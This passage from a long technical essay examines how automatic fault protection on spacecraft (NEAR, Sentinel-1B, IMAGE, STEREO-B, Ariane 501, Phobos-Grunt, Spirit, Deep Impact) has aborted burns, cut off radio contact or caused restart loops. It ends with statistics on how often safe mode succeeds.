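When a burn has to finish, the simplest way to prevent a needless stop is to have the software ignore a monitor during an expected disturbance. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that NEAR's software should have ignored the accelerometers during engine start, or at least filtered their readings more heavily or raised the limit.

Ignoring the monitor's readings for one second would have left it active for 99.9% of the 15-minute burn. In that second, a real sideways push of 0.15 m/s² would have added only 0.15 m/s of sideways velocity. Disabling the monitor for the whole burn would have been much riskier, because a real fault could then have pushed NEAR off course for the rest of the burn.

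Other monitors should respond sooner during a burn. After the accident, NEAR's team lowered the momentum threshold for an immediate dump from 6 newton-metre-seconds to 4 during burns, and restored the higher limit afterwards. The team considered the 30-minute warm-up undesirable after an abort, and an immediate dump avoids it.

Special settings like these add a risk, because something has to switch them off again. Thruster control was the right setting for NEAR's burn, but the trouble began when it stayed on afterwards. The board wanted engineers to review and test changes to settings as carefully as changes to code, and to simulate aborts before any critical burn, since an abort uses settings and commands that a successful burn never does.

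If the equipment itself fails, the software can switch to a backup and continue. Cassini had two main engines and needed a burn of about 96 minutes to enter orbit around Saturn in 2004. Engineers had programmed the spacecraft to switch to the second engine if the first failed, without waiting for a command from Earth. The first engine completed the burn.

If a burn is interrupted and then resumes, a timer set in advance will end it too early. Suppose a probe has to slow down by 600 metres per second and its engine slows it by 0.1 metres per second each second, so the burn takes 6,000 seconds. If switching engines takes 200 seconds, a timer set for 6,000 seconds will stop the burn 20 metres per second short. Software that adds up the measured acceleration will keep the engine on until the probe has slowed by the full 600 metres per second. The probe may need to slow down by a little more than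 that, because the delay moves part of the burn farther from the planet, where it is less effective.

A computer restart is harder to handle, because the software loses its place in the sequence. Designers can have the software record each completed step, such as pressurising the tanks, turning to the burn attitude or igniting the engine, in memory that survives a restart. The restarted computer then resumes from the last recorded step instead of cancelling the sequence. It should check the attitude before it relights the engine, since the craft may have drifted during the restart.

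A burn can still work if the spacecraft's attitude is imperfect. If the engine points at an angle θ off the right direction, the useful part of its thrust is proportional to cos θ. A 20-degree error leaves 94% of the braking force, though it also produces a sideways force of about a third of the thrust. At 60 degrees only half the braking force is left, and beyond 90 degrees the engine speeds the craft up. For a burn to enter orbit, the software could therefore tolerate an error that would justify stopping a routine burn, as long as the sideways force did not steer the craft into the planet. But past some point the burn can no longer succeed, and stopping at least saves fuel.

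### When stopping early is better

Some burns can wait, and it may be best to stop these at the first sign of trouble. Sentinel-1B, a European radar satellite, lost the power supply to its radar in December 2021. In 2023 ESA's controllers began lowering its orbit so that it would re-enter the atmosphere within 25 years. This took a long series of burns, so interrupting one would only delay the work. *Expect the best, plan for the worst* (Sintes Arroyo, Gison and O'Connell, 2025) describes a response that the controllers added to stop a burn before it could cause a safe mode.

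To lower the orbit faster, the operators used four small thrusters that had previously controlled the satellite's attitude only after launch and in safe mode. All four fired together, so any difference in thrust would turn the satellite, and the reaction wheels had to compensate. Each thruster was rated at one newton, but they wore unevenly. In July 2023, one of the burns ended in safe mode after a wheel exceeded its speed limit while compensating. At that point, three thrusters were producing between 0.56 and 0.58 newtons and the fourth only 0.47.

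Safe mode kept Sentinel-1B stable, but the satellite couldn't manoeuvre in that mode. Returning it to normal typically took many people a full working day. The delay was inconvenient for the campaign, and it was also dangerous because the satellite might have needed to avoid a collision that day.

The controllers had expected the thrusters to become uneven as the fuel ran out, so they had already designed a way to stop a burn early, which they adapted for the worn thrusters. The existing software put the satellite into safe mode if a wheel passed 385 radians per second, or about 3,700 revolutions per minute. For the first simulations, the controllers set the limit for stopping a burn lower, at 250 radians per second. If a wheel passed that limit, the software would stop the thrusters, block any later burns stored on board, and switch off both the main and the backup thrusters. The satellite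 would stay in its normal mode, so it could still carry out a collision avoidance manoeuvre.

If the new response failed, the old limit would still trigger safe mode. The two limits had to be far enough apart to give the new response time to work before safe mode began. But the new limit had to be high enough that the ordinary disturbances of a burn would not trip it. The controllers used flight data to measure those disturbances and a simulator to choose the limits.

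Sintes Arroyo and colleagues report that the new response reduced interruptions and recovery times, and they plan to use it on other Sentinel-1 satellites. They worked on the system themselves, but the case for the new response doesn't depend much on their assessment. It saves at least a day of recovery when an alarm is correct, and a false alarm means losing one burn, which controllers can repeat.

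But a satellite that stops halfway through a collision avoidance manoeuvre may still be in danger. The controllers can therefore disable the new monitors before such a burn. The original safe mode limits stay active, so a large enough disturbance would still stop the thrusters.

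## How can protection cut a spacecraft off from the people who could repair it?

Controllers were able to rescue TOMS-EP and send NEAR back towards Eros because both spacecraft could still receive commands. If a protective response to a minor fault turns off the radio, or leaves the antenna or solar panels facing the wrong way, controllers may be unable to undo it, and the fault can end the mission.

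An automatic power switch probably cut off contact with NASA's IMAGE satellite in 2005, and an error in fault protection reportedly did the same with Otter 24C in 2026. NASA lost contact with its STEREO-B spacecraft in 2014 while testing a timer meant to restore lost contact.

### Otter 24C's radio

Otter 24C was the first in a series of satellites that Starfish Space, a startup in Washington state, is building to inspect and service other satellites. It launched on October 1, 2026 (Friesen, *NASA's SSPICY Mission to Demonstrate In-Space Inspection Technologies*, 2026). The 335-kilogram craft was to approach four dead American satellites over two years and examine them closely (Кадук, *Первая в истории стыковка спутников на орбите*, 2026). The mission cost $15 million, according to Boyle's *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission* (2026).

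Otter 24C went silent during commissioning, the period of tests and calibration after launch, and Starfish announced the loss on November 3. Investigators found that an error in the fault protection had kept the radio off and made two-way contact impossible (林, *美國太空總署檢視退役衛星任務受挫 太空船失聯凸顯軌道挑戰*, 2026). Starfish, NASA and the satellite company Astro Digital agreed that they could not recover the craft (Wall, *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft*, 2026).

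It's still unclear whether fault protection turned the radio off. Кадук writes that the error led to the shutdown, while 林 writes only that it kept the radio off. The loss would count as self-inflicted if the software started it by shutting down a working radio, or if something else turned the radio off and the software made a recoverable fault permanent by blocking its return. It would not count if the software merely failed to turn the radio back on.

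The trigger also remains unexplained, as does the lack of any later step that turned the radio back on. The satellite had stopped transmitting, so investigators presumably relied on its last telemetry and on copies of its software. Greg Stover, who directs NASA's advanced research and technology work, defended such demonstrations as a fast way to test new systems and learn from them, which is a reasonable case for taking risks but doesn't explain the failure.

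A second layer of protection can restore a radio after the first layer fails. In July 2022, an improperly formatted command from controllers disabled the radio on CAPSTONE, a small NASA spacecraft on its way to the Moon. The fault detection system should have restarted the radio at once, but a software flaw kept it from doing so. The craft's autonomous flight software eventually cleared the fault, and contact returned.

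### One switch for both halves of the radio

NASA's IMAGE spacecraft studied the region of space that the Earth's magnetic field controls. It was designed to last two years and was in its sixth year when an antenna in Australia picked up no signal from it on December 18, 2005. Everything had looked normal at the end of the previous contact, about eight and a half hours earlier. *IMAGE Failure Review Board Final Presentation* (Prior, 2006) describes how the board worked through the possible causes.

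The satellite's transponder combined a receiver and a transmitter with separate power converters, so a fault inside one should have left the other working. But a single electronic switch supplied power to both.

The switch also acted as a circuit breaker. It cut the power if the current jumped to somewhere between 80 and 120 amperes within about 25 millionths of a second, which would normally mean a short circuit. A single energetic particle striking the circuit that measured the current could also trip the switch without a short circuit. The board judged this false alarm to be the most likely cause. Investigators had already blamed it for three anomalies on two other NASA satellites, EO-1 and WMAP, which used the same kind of switch.

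Three provisions that might have restored the power did not:

- **The onboard fault software** could turn the switch back on after a reported trip, but the switch did not report this kind. Its status signal still showed that it was on, so the software had no reason to act.
- **Commands from Earth** could not reset it. The power unit rejected any command to that switch, which protected the radio from an operator turning it off by mistake. With no power to the receiver, the commands could not get through anyway.
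- **The command-loss timer** restarted the main computer after 72 hours without a command and put the satellite into safe mode. That restart did not turn the transponder's switch off and on again.

Controllers couldn't be sure that the receiver was dead, and any command that got through would reset the timer to 72 hours, so they had to choose between sending commands and letting the timer run out. They sent commands blindly on December 18 and 19, then waited. On December 22, three days after the last attempt, they still had no signal, and they resumed commanding the next day with increasing power.

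Controllers also tried to find out whether IMAGE could still receive commands even though its transmitter was silent. A US Air Force observatory in Hawaii measured the satellite's spin at 0.478 turns per minute, almost exactly the last known rate. In February and again in March, controllers commanded it to spin up to 0.52 turns per minute and switch on heaters. A change in spin would have shown that the receiver worked, but bad weather ruined all nine follow-up observations up to mid-April, when the board presented its findings.

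### How battery protection could block a rescue

IMAGE had one automatic reset left. If its supply voltage fell to 21 volts, the power unit would disconnect all the equipment and reconnect it when the voltage recovered, which would also reset the transponder's switch. The next chance for this reset was in October 2007, when the satellite would spend up to 160 minutes at a time in the Earth's shadow, running on its battery.

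However, another rule would turn off the heaters once the battery had supplied 14.7 ampere-hours, and would turn off the main computer half an hour later. The board expected the battery to have supplied that much after about 134 minutes, with 26 minutes of shadow left. It estimated that the ageing battery could supply 16.4 ampere-hours before its voltage fell to 22 volts.

With the heaters running, the satellite drew about 9 amperes. If they had stayed on until the end of the eclipse, the battery would have had to supply

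14.7 + 9 × (26/60) ≈ 18.6 ampere-hours

This is more than the estimated capacity, so the voltage would probably have dropped far enough for a reset. With the heaters off, the satellite drew only about 1.2 amperes, for a total of

14.7 + 1.2 × (26/60) ≈ 15.2 ampere-hours

The battery could supply that much without falling to 22 volts, so the rule that protected the battery would probably prevent the reset that could bring back the radio. The board considered a revival unlikely but possible, partly because there was some evidence that the reset happened at 24 volts, which the battery would reach sooner.

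NASA received no signal from the IMAGE satellite in October 2007 and gave up on it. In January 2018 Scott Tilley, an amateur radio astronomer in Canada, detected a signal from IMAGE while looking for a different satellite. NASA confirmed the identification on January 30 and read some of the satellite's telemetry, but never returned it to service.

The reappearance showed that the transmitter had not failed permanently and that power could return to it without a repair. This fits the board's explanation, but it doesn't prove that a particle tripped the switch or show when the power came back.

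The satellite may have got its radio back because its battery had lost too much capacity for the battery's own protection to work. Long eclipses recur about every three and a half years, and the board assumed that the battery was losing about 1.6 ampere-hours of capacity a year. At that rate, it would have had about 10.7 ampere-hours left by the next eclipse season, around 2011. The protection rule assumed a battery of the original size, so it would still have waited until 14.7 ampere-hours had been drained before turning off the heaters. The voltage would have fallen to the reset level first. This is a rough extrapolation from the board's figures.

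### The timer test on STEREO-B

NASA's twin STEREO spacecraft observed the Sun from different directions. As they orbited the Sun, STEREO-A moved ahead of the Earth and STEREO-B fell behind. By 2014 both were approaching the far side of the Sun, where the Sun would block their radio signals for weeks.

Like IMAGE, each STEREO craft had a command-loss timer that restarted it after 72 hours without a command. The timer can't distinguish a broken receiver from a planned silence, so it would keep restarting a healthy craft behind the Sun. A 90-day silence, for example, would cause about 30 restarts. If each had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of getting through all of them would be

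0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

A restart that is safe enough in a rare emergency may therefore be too risky to repeat for months. These restarts could not restore contact while the Sun was in the way, so they would add risk for little benefit. It made sense to test the restart while controllers could still intervene.

Controllers stopped sending commands to STEREO-B and let the timer run out. On October 1, 2014, the spacecraft restarted as planned and began transmitting, but its signal was weaker than expected and soon disappeared.

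The little telemetry that arrived suggested that the star tracker had not yet found the craft's attitude, so the software had turned on the inertial measurement unit (IMU). One of the unit's gyroscopes had apparently failed and was reporting a rotation that wasn't happening. The software probably set the craft spinning by trying to stop this false rotation, much as Hitomi's software did in 2016. The spin turned the antenna away from Earth and left the solar panels without enough sunlight.

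The timer and the restart worked as intended, and the radio still worked. The restart caused the problem by taking the spacecraft out of a stable attitude and making it depend on a faulty sensor. But the telemetry ended too early to confirm this sequence, so the explanation is less certain than the one for Hitomi.

Controllers kept trying to reach STEREO-B and detected it again on August 21, 2016, after almost 23 months. It was still spinning, which kept its axis pointing in roughly the same direction, so the sunlight on its panels changed as it moved around the Sun. That change may have helped it regain power. It had little power when controllers found it, and they could not stop the spin. They last heard from it on September 23, 2016, and NASA ended regular recovery attempts in October 2018.

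### What the designers had learned from two spacecraft

An IMU had already failed on STEREO-A six months after launch. Cancro and Trela (2009) recount in *STEREO Fault Protection Challenges and Lessons Learned* that the engineers did not fully understand why, so they worked out how STEREO-A could survive a second failure. They preferred to keep STEREO-B's configuration as similar as possible, since different settings would make operator errors more likely. The engineers had thus considered losing an IMU years before 2014, but an IMU that stops working is easier to handle than one that keeps supplying plausible but false readings.

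Having two spacecraft helped engineers diagnose an earlier fault. After launch, switches on STEREO-A indicated that its main antenna had not fully unfolded. Engineers compared how each spacecraft had rotated when its antenna moved. The motions matched, so they concluded that a switch had failed. This kind of comparison needs telemetry from both spacecraft, and in 2014 STEREO-B had sent very little.

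The ground tests had also shown that fault protection could leave a STEREO spacecraft unresponsive. The team planned 31 tests of the system. It ran ten "core" tests on both spacecraft and repeated them after software changes, but each of the others had to succeed only once, on either spacecraft. In one of these other tests, engineers simulated a fault in the onboard clock. Fault protection failed to correct the fault, and the spacecraft stopped responding. The engineers fixed a software error, repeated the test successfully and did not schedule it again.

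The failure returned in later software versions, and the team found it only because colleagues used the same tests to check a hardware simulator. The test was not a core one because operators could work around the clock fault, but a workaround that depends on commands is useless if the craft cannot respond. Cancro and Trela acknowledge that it arguably should have become a core test after the first failure. Even an unlikely fault deserves repeated testing if it can end contact, because its consequences are so hard to reverse.

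### Keeping a way back

Designers can prevent the most direct loss of contact by forbidding any automatic response that disables the last means of reversing that response. The IMAGE board recommended that a receiver have a backup either in its power switching or in the sensing of whether it is on, even on a satellite with few other backups. Prior notes that spacecraft builders typically wire the receiver permanently to the power supply, and that a rule then proposed at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center called for this, with a switch only for the transmitter. Controllers can then command the transmitter back on if the software turns it off by mistake.

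If a permanently connected receiver develops a short circuit, it can pull down the voltage for the whole spacecraft. Two receivers with separate circuit breakers avoid this, provided that no single fault or response can turn off both. A smaller satellite may have room for only one receiver. Its breaker can still cut the power, but should try to restore it after a set time.

On IMAGE, the timer could have turned the transponder's switch off and on again after 72 hours of silence, whatever the switch's status signal showed. If the short circuit had been real, the breaker would normally have tripped again within microseconds, so an unnecessary attempt would have done very little harm. The lack of any attempt probably led to the loss of the mission.

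Controllers also need the craft to have enough power and to be oriented so that its antenna can pick up their signal. STEREO-B lost control of its orientation, and Lunar Trailblazer's battery ran down while its radio was unable to establish two-way contact. Engineers should therefore check how each fault response affects the receiver, power and orientation. If a restart leaves the receiver on but turns the solar panels away from the Sun, the craft will still lose contact when its battery runs out.

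If the silence continues, the spacecraft should try different equipment instead of waiting in the same configuration. Phobos-Grunt, a Russian Mars probe stranded in Earth orbit in 2011, waited for commands that it could not receive. A craft with two receivers, two transmitters and two antennas that can be connected in any combination has eight combinations to try. If it spends six hours on each, it will try them all in two days, and controllers who know the schedule can send commands suited to each one. But the battery must last that long, so a craft that is losing power should start with the combinations most likely to work, or spend less time on each.

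The best timer setting depends on the mission. A shorter setting starts the search sooner but restarts healthy craft more often. Before a planned silence, controllers can set the timer to run slightly longer than the silence, if the hardware allows, and restore the usual setting afterwards. If they forget, the craft could take months to respond to a real radio failure.

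## Why do backups and restarts sometimes repeat the fault?

Switching to a backup receiver or computer gets around a broken part, but it doesn't help if both units contain the same mistake. An identical backup failed for this reason on Ariane 501 in 1996. Restarts have a similar weakness, because a computer may reload whatever stopped it. They contributed to the loss of Phobos-Grunt in 2011 and probably to the loss of Deep Impact in 2013. They also contributed to a crisis in 2004 that could have ended the Mars rover Spirit's mission.

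### A number too large for both units

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on June 4, 1996, as Flight 501. It flew normally until about 37 seconds after the ignition command, then veered off course, broke up and exploded.

The rocket had two inertial reference systems, each with gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer that calculated attitude and speed. They had identical hardware and software, and both ran throughout the flight. The main computer steered using one of them and would switch to the other if the first failed.

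The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software calculated this value as a 64-bit floating-point number, then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. When the value went past that range, the conversion produced an error.

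The specification required a unit that hit any such error to report the failure, save the details in memory and shut down its processor. The backup hit the error first and shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.

The active unit then sent diagnostic data over the link that normally carried flight data. The main computer read the diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air tore off its boosters, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

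The rocket did not need the calculation that failed. It was part of a routine that aligned the unit before launch by finding the vertical and true north, which works only while the rocket is still. In flight, the routine treats the rocket's motion as sensor error, so its results are meaningless. On the older Ariane 4, it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that a late hold in the countdown would not force the launch team to repeat an alignment of 45 minutes or more. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The routine would have stopped automatically about ten seconds after the error.

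Ariane 4 never reached the limit, but Ariane 5 did because it gained horizontal speed five times as fast. Engineers had checked the software for conversions that might overflow and found seven variables at risk. To limit the computer's workload, they protected only four and left three, including the horizontal bias, that they believed were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody checked that belief against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. The full-flight simulations didn't reveal the problem because they used a software model in place of the real unit.

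### Why the shutdown rule seemed sensible

Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense if faults are random. Suppose each of two units has a one-in-1,000 chance of a hardware failure during a launch. If one fails, it may send false data, while the other will almost certainly work. Both would fail in only about one launch in a million.

A design error changes this calculation. As Prokop (2022), in *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence*, explains to NASA engineers, computers running the same software will normally fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose one failure in 20 is of this kind. The chance of losing both units is then at least

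0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

or one launch in 20,000, which is 50 times worse than the first estimate.

Lions attributes the rule to the Ariane programme's culture of considering only random hardware failures. The overflow alone would not have ended the flight, but the shutdowns did because they switched off two healthy units. Neither unit could restart, since recalculating the attitude in flight was too difficult. The board wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct.

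The board also recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best estimate. On Ariane 501, that estimate would probably have been good, since the error was in a routine that the flight no longer needed. But a best estimate can be badly wrong, as Schiaparelli's estimate of its attitude was, so it needs a label showing other software how reliable it is. Ariane's diagnostic data also needed a label, so that the main computer would not steer by it.

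### Waiting in the wrong orbit

Phobos-Grunt was a Russian probe meant to collect soil from Phobos, a moon of Mars. It reached Earth orbit on November 9, 2011, and should have fired its engine a few hours later to leave for Mars, but it never did.

Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, published its main conclusions only in Russian, but Oberg's *Open issues with the official Phobos-Grunt accident report* translates the key paragraphs. Two units of the main computer restarted, interrupting the departure sequence. The probe then turned to the Sun and waited for commands in the X-band, a range of radio frequencies its designers had intended for the flight to Mars.

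A probe far from Earth moves slowly across the sky, so a ground station can follow it for hours. In low orbit, Phobos-Grunt moved fast and was visible only briefly. Ground stations couldn't point their antennas at it accurately enough, according to Scientific American's *Controversy Surrounds Russia's Claim that Cosmic Rays Caused Mars Mission Failure*, and took almost two weeks to make contact.

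Safe mode may have made this harder. The probe fired its thrusters to keep its solar panels facing the Sun, which gradually raised the lowest point of its orbit and made its position harder for controllers to predict.

After one of the contacts, the probe's transmitter stayed on, and Roscosmos did not explain why. Zak reports that the transmitter used around 200 watts to send a 40-watt signal, even while the probe was in Earth's shadow. The batteries were empty by November 29, and the probe fell back to Earth on January 15, 2012.

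### What restarted both computers?

Roscosmos blamed heavy charged particles from space. It said they corrupted the computers' working memory, and that a watchdog timer then restarted both units. The Moscow Times (2012) reports that the agency's head, Vladimir Popovkin, also suggested that a low-quality imported component might have been vulnerable to radiation.

Steven McClure, who led the radiation effects group at JPL, told Oberg that two identical failures so soon after launch were "pretty unlikely". Suppose, as a rough estimate, that radiation independently restarts each computer once a month on average, which would be a poor record. The chance that both restart within a minute of each other during a given two-hour period is then about one in eight million. A double restart is much more likely if one particle can affect both computers. The official text mentions two memory chips of the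 same type side by side in one housing, but the translation leaves it unclear whether both computers depended on them.

A software error could easily have stopped both computers at once. Zak describes a leaked report in which the group that investigated the flight control system blamed a design error and a lack of ground testing. According to another leak, the main computer was using more than 90% of its processing capacity in tests after the failure, which could cause crashes as more equipment switched on. News accounts of the official findings also differed. *Russia: Computer crash doomed Phobos-Grunt* (Clark, 2012) cites a Russian news agency's report that the commission had found a programming error.

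Lavochkin, the company that built the probe, tried to reproduce the failure by simulating interference and software errors, but neither caused it. This weakens the software explanation slightly, although the tests may have missed the right combination of events. A software error still seems more likely than two independent particle hits, but neither explanation has been proved.

The official explanation doesn't clear the designers either. McClure said that the chip had never been certified for space. *Phobos-Grunt Failure Report Released* (Friedman, 2012) takes the report as evidence of a design failure that adequate testing might have caught. Whatever caused the restarts, safe mode left the probe waiting for commands in an orbit where controllers could hardly reach it. The official findings attribute the loss to that response, so the loss counts as self-inflicted.

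### Spirit's full memory

NASA's rover Spirit had been on Mars for less than three weeks when it stopped sending data on January 21, 2004. Reeves and Neilson, who were in charge of the rover's flight software and fault protection respectively, describe the recovery in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*.

Spirit stored its data as files in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. Each time the computer started, it listed these files in its working memory. The list also kept an entry for each deleted file until a new file reused it. A directory that had shrunk from 1,000 files to ten would still need space for about 1,000 entries. Deleting files therefore freed space in flash memory but not in working memory.

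Two wrong settings turned this flaw into a crisis. The first let the list grow without limit, in steps of 256 kilobytes, until it had used up the roughly four megabytes of free working memory. The second made the software suspend the whole task running a file operation when that operation needed more memory than was left. The software should have cancelled the operation instead.

On January 21, a calibration created so many new files that the memory ran out. A health monitor detected the suspended task and restarted the computer, as designed. The computer rebuilt the same list from the flash memory, ran out of memory the next time it tried to create a file, and restarted again.

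At first these restarts were hours apart, because the memory ran out only when an activity created new files. By the next day, the rover was probably in a continuous loop. Its software waited 15 minutes before each of the first two restarts and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern, a rate of 48 restarts a day. The rover also alternated between two stored copies of its software, but both copies read the same files.

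The loop also drained the battery. Spirit normally slept from mid-afternoon until the next morning, apart from short radio sessions. Before the rover could sleep, its shutdown routine had to wait for the file system to finish its work. The suspended task had locked the file system and the routine had no time limit, so it kept waiting and the rover stayed on all night.

On the third day, the team ordered a shutdown. Fifty minutes later, they commanded the rover to send a short radio signal, which it could not do if it was asleep. The signal arrived, so they knew the shutdown had failed. That night, the low battery triggered a fault response that should have shut the rover down, but this shutdown failed for the same reason. Finally, a separate circuit board, which protected the batteries, disconnected them, and the electronics switched off until sunrise.

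The engineers had one command that could break the loop. The radio hardware could carry it out without the main software, by setting a few bits in a register. When the computer next started, it checked those bits and created an empty file system in working memory instead of opening the flash memory. This "crippled mode" gave Spirit only a tenth of its usual file space, and files stored there were lost when the power went off. But the computer could start normally and shut down. After ordering a shutdown in this mode, the team commanded another signal and was relieved to receive nothing, a sign that the computer had shut down.

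Turning off the power also cleared the register, so the team had to send the command again each morning. Six days after regaining control, they deleted many old files and directories from the flight to Mars, and the rover started normally. They later erased the whole flash memory, and Spirit resumed science about two weeks after the first restart.

Reeves and Neilson write that without crippled mode, the mission "may well have been lost". The evidence supports them, since every automatic restart had failed, though they are judging a system they helped build. The wait before each restart also helped. On the third day, one radio session fell within an hour-long wait and ran to the end, and its data revealed the loop. Alternating between software copies didn't stop the restarts, which suggested that corrupted software wasn't the cause.

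Data from one long ground test could have revealed the flaw before launch. It showed free memory steadily shrinking, but nobody analysed it because the schedule was tight and the task had low priority.

### A date that the software could not handle

NASA's Deep Impact probe completed its planned mission in July 2005, when it released a projectile into the path of a comet, and it kept working for eight more years. Controllers contacted it about once a week and last heard from it on August 8, 2013. They lost contact sometime between August 11 and 14, according to the team's statement in *Deep Impact in trouble* (Lakdawalla, 2013).

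Michael A'Hearn, the mission's chief scientist, compared the cause to the Y2K problem. National Geographic (2013) reports his explanation that the fault protection software would have misread any date after August 11, 2013, and restarted the computer endlessly. He told Spaceflight Now that the onboard time had overflowed. A restart doesn't turn back the date, so the software would have faced the same problem each time. Without a working computer, the probe could have lost control of its orientation and turned its antenna away from Earth and its solar panels away from the Sun.

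The date suggests that a clock counter overflowed. A 32-bit counter can hold 4,294,967,296 values. If it counts tenths of a second from the start of 2000, it runs out after 4,971 days and 39 minutes, early on August 11, 2013. This would be much like Ariane's error, except that the number took more than 13 years to become too large. But the matching date doesn't prove that Deep Impact used such a counter.

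JPL's *NASA's Deep Space Comet Hunter Mission Comes to an End* (2013) states that the exact cause is unknown and mentions only a potential problem with "computer time tagging". If A'Hearn was right, fault protection destroyed the probe, but JPL's statement alone is not enough to classify the loss as self-inflicted.

### What a restart can clear

Restarting is a sensible response to frozen software. The Moon probe Clementine used up its thruster fuel in 1994 when its software froze and it had no effective watchdog timer to trigger a restart. But a restart mainly clears temporary state, such as working memory and tasks in progress, so a cause that lies elsewhere will still be there afterwards.

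| Where the fault lies | Does a restart clear it? | Does an identical backup avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Usually | Usually, unless the same event affects both |
| Broken equipment | Rarely | Yes |
| Stored files or settings | No | Only if the backup has a good copy |
| Program code | Only until the same conditions recur | No, if it faces the same conditions |
| The clock | Only if the restart resets the clock | No, if it uses the same time |

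The Patriot missile system shows why the last row matters. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because a rounding error had grown with the time since the battery's last restart. A restart would have cleared the error, because the system counted time from when it was switched on. Deep Impact's fault depended on the calendar date, so a restart could not clear it.

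Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* examines 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace, and judges that a restart would have solved only four, or about 7%. In 47 of the incidents, the software kept running but behaved wrongly, and a restart would have solved only one, the Patriot failure. In the other eight, the software stopped or lagged badly, and a restart would have solved three.

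Restarts work more often than the 7% figure suggests, because problems that a restart quickly fixes rarely become notable incidents and so rarely make the list. The judgements are also subjective, and the list omits Phobos-Grunt and Deep Impact. But the list still shows that restarts offer little protection against the software errors that cause serious harm.

### Counting the restarts

The simplest way out of a loop is to count restarts and change something after a few failures. Suppose 90% of faults are temporary, and a restart clears nine in ten of those but none of the others. If one restart has failed, the chance that the fault is permanent rises from 10% to

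0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 53%

After two failures it is about 92%, and a third identical restart has a 7% chance of working. By then, trying something else makes more sense.

The computer must store its count of restarts where a restart can't erase it, and designers have to decide when to set the count back to zero. If an hour of normal running clears it, the software will miss a slow loop like the one Spirit was in on the first day, when the restarts were hours apart. If nothing clears it, unrelated restarts over several years will add up to the limit.

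The software's response to reaching its restart limit also matters. Lunar Trailblazer's fault management could go no further when its restarts hit a preset maximum in 2025. Spirit's engineers chose a better response. Their April 2004 software update made the rover enter crippled mode by itself after repeated restarts. The update also limited how long the shutdown routine would wait for the file system. If the shutdown still failed, a hardware alarm clock would cut the power and turn it back on.

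### Starting with less

A simpler start-up state works if it leaves out the part that contains the fault, so designers have to guess in advance which part that might be. Spirit's crippled mode avoided its flash memory, but skipping stored files would not have helped Deep Impact if its fault protection still read the date. Deep Impact would have needed to ignore the saved time and start from a default date. Controllers could then have sent a correction, if the software could handle the new date.

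A reduced state also has drawbacks. Spirit would have lost much of its scientific value if it had stayed in crippled mode, and a reduced state can leave errors undetected until an emergency, as Hitomi's safe mode did.

Removing the original flaw can be risky too. The most direct repair for Spirit would have been to limit how much memory the file list could use. Its engineers decided against this because the limit might have exposed untested behaviour. Instead, they made the software clear the entries for deleted files at each start, and controllers monitored the free memory.

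### Making the backup different

A backup with different software might avoid the main system's error, but different programmers often make similar mistakes. Prokop cites an experiment by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson in which several programs written from the same specification failed together substantially more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Using different programming languages made little difference.

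Programs written from the same specification can also all be missing whatever it omits. Prokop found that 40% of the 55 incidents came from missing code, and therefore recommends giving the backup its own requirements and tests. On Ariane 5, a second team working from the same specification would also have lacked the new trajectory, though it might have avoided the 16-bit conversion by luck.

Prokop reports that none of the 55 incidents came from an operating system, and concludes that running a different one on the backup is less valuable. But Spirit is among those incidents, and its flawed file library came with a commercial operating system. A backup with another operating system might have avoided that flaw, even if its software was otherwise like the primary's.

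A full second system is expensive, and engineers have to test both systems and the switch between them. NASA therefore recommends a backup that is simpler than the main software as well as different from it. Spirit's battery board fits this description. It could not run the rover or repair the file system, but it could disconnect the batteries without using the software that had failed. The rover then restarted at sunrise with the same full memory and still needed a command from Earth to break the loop.

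## Would the spacecraft have been safer with human decisions, or with no automatic response?

The failures described so far are a selected sample, so they may make automatic responses look more dangerous than they are. Agencies investigate lost spacecraft, but when a probe enters safe mode and resumes work two days later, the only public record may be a short press release. A fair test has to include these routine cases, along with spacecraft that had no working automatic response or whose controllers overruled it.

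### How often does safe mode work?

In 2018, Travis Imken and colleagues at JPL made the first systematic count of entries into safe mode. They found 240 by 21 NASA interplanetary spacecraft, starting with Galileo, launched in 1989. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey fitted curves to these data in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (2019), which gave an average of 245 days between entries and about 56 hours for each recovery. A typical spacecraft therefore enters safe mode about three times every two years and spends about 1% of its mission recovering.

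Some records were incomplete, so *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, 2018) had usable data for about 180 intervals and 120 recovery times. Between 71% and 75% of recoveries ended within 72 hours, depending on the curve.

The averages also hide large differences between missions. Cassini's entry into safe mode in November 2010 was only its second in more than six years at Saturn, according to JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft*. Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter entered safe mode four times in 2009 alone.

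Imken's team sorted the causes into environment, hardware, software, operations and unknown. Pujari found that the entries with unknown causes seemed to follow two patterns, one in which the next entry came within about 100 days and another in which it could take up to 700. Some of these faults may have returned quickly because nobody had found and fixed them, but Pujari leaves the question open.

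Safe mode played a direct part in the loss of one of the 21 spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, and endless restarts may have destroyed another, Deep Impact. That is one or two losses in about 240 safe-mode entries, or 0.4% to 0.8%. This estimate is rough because there were so few losses, and two in 240 would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2.6%.

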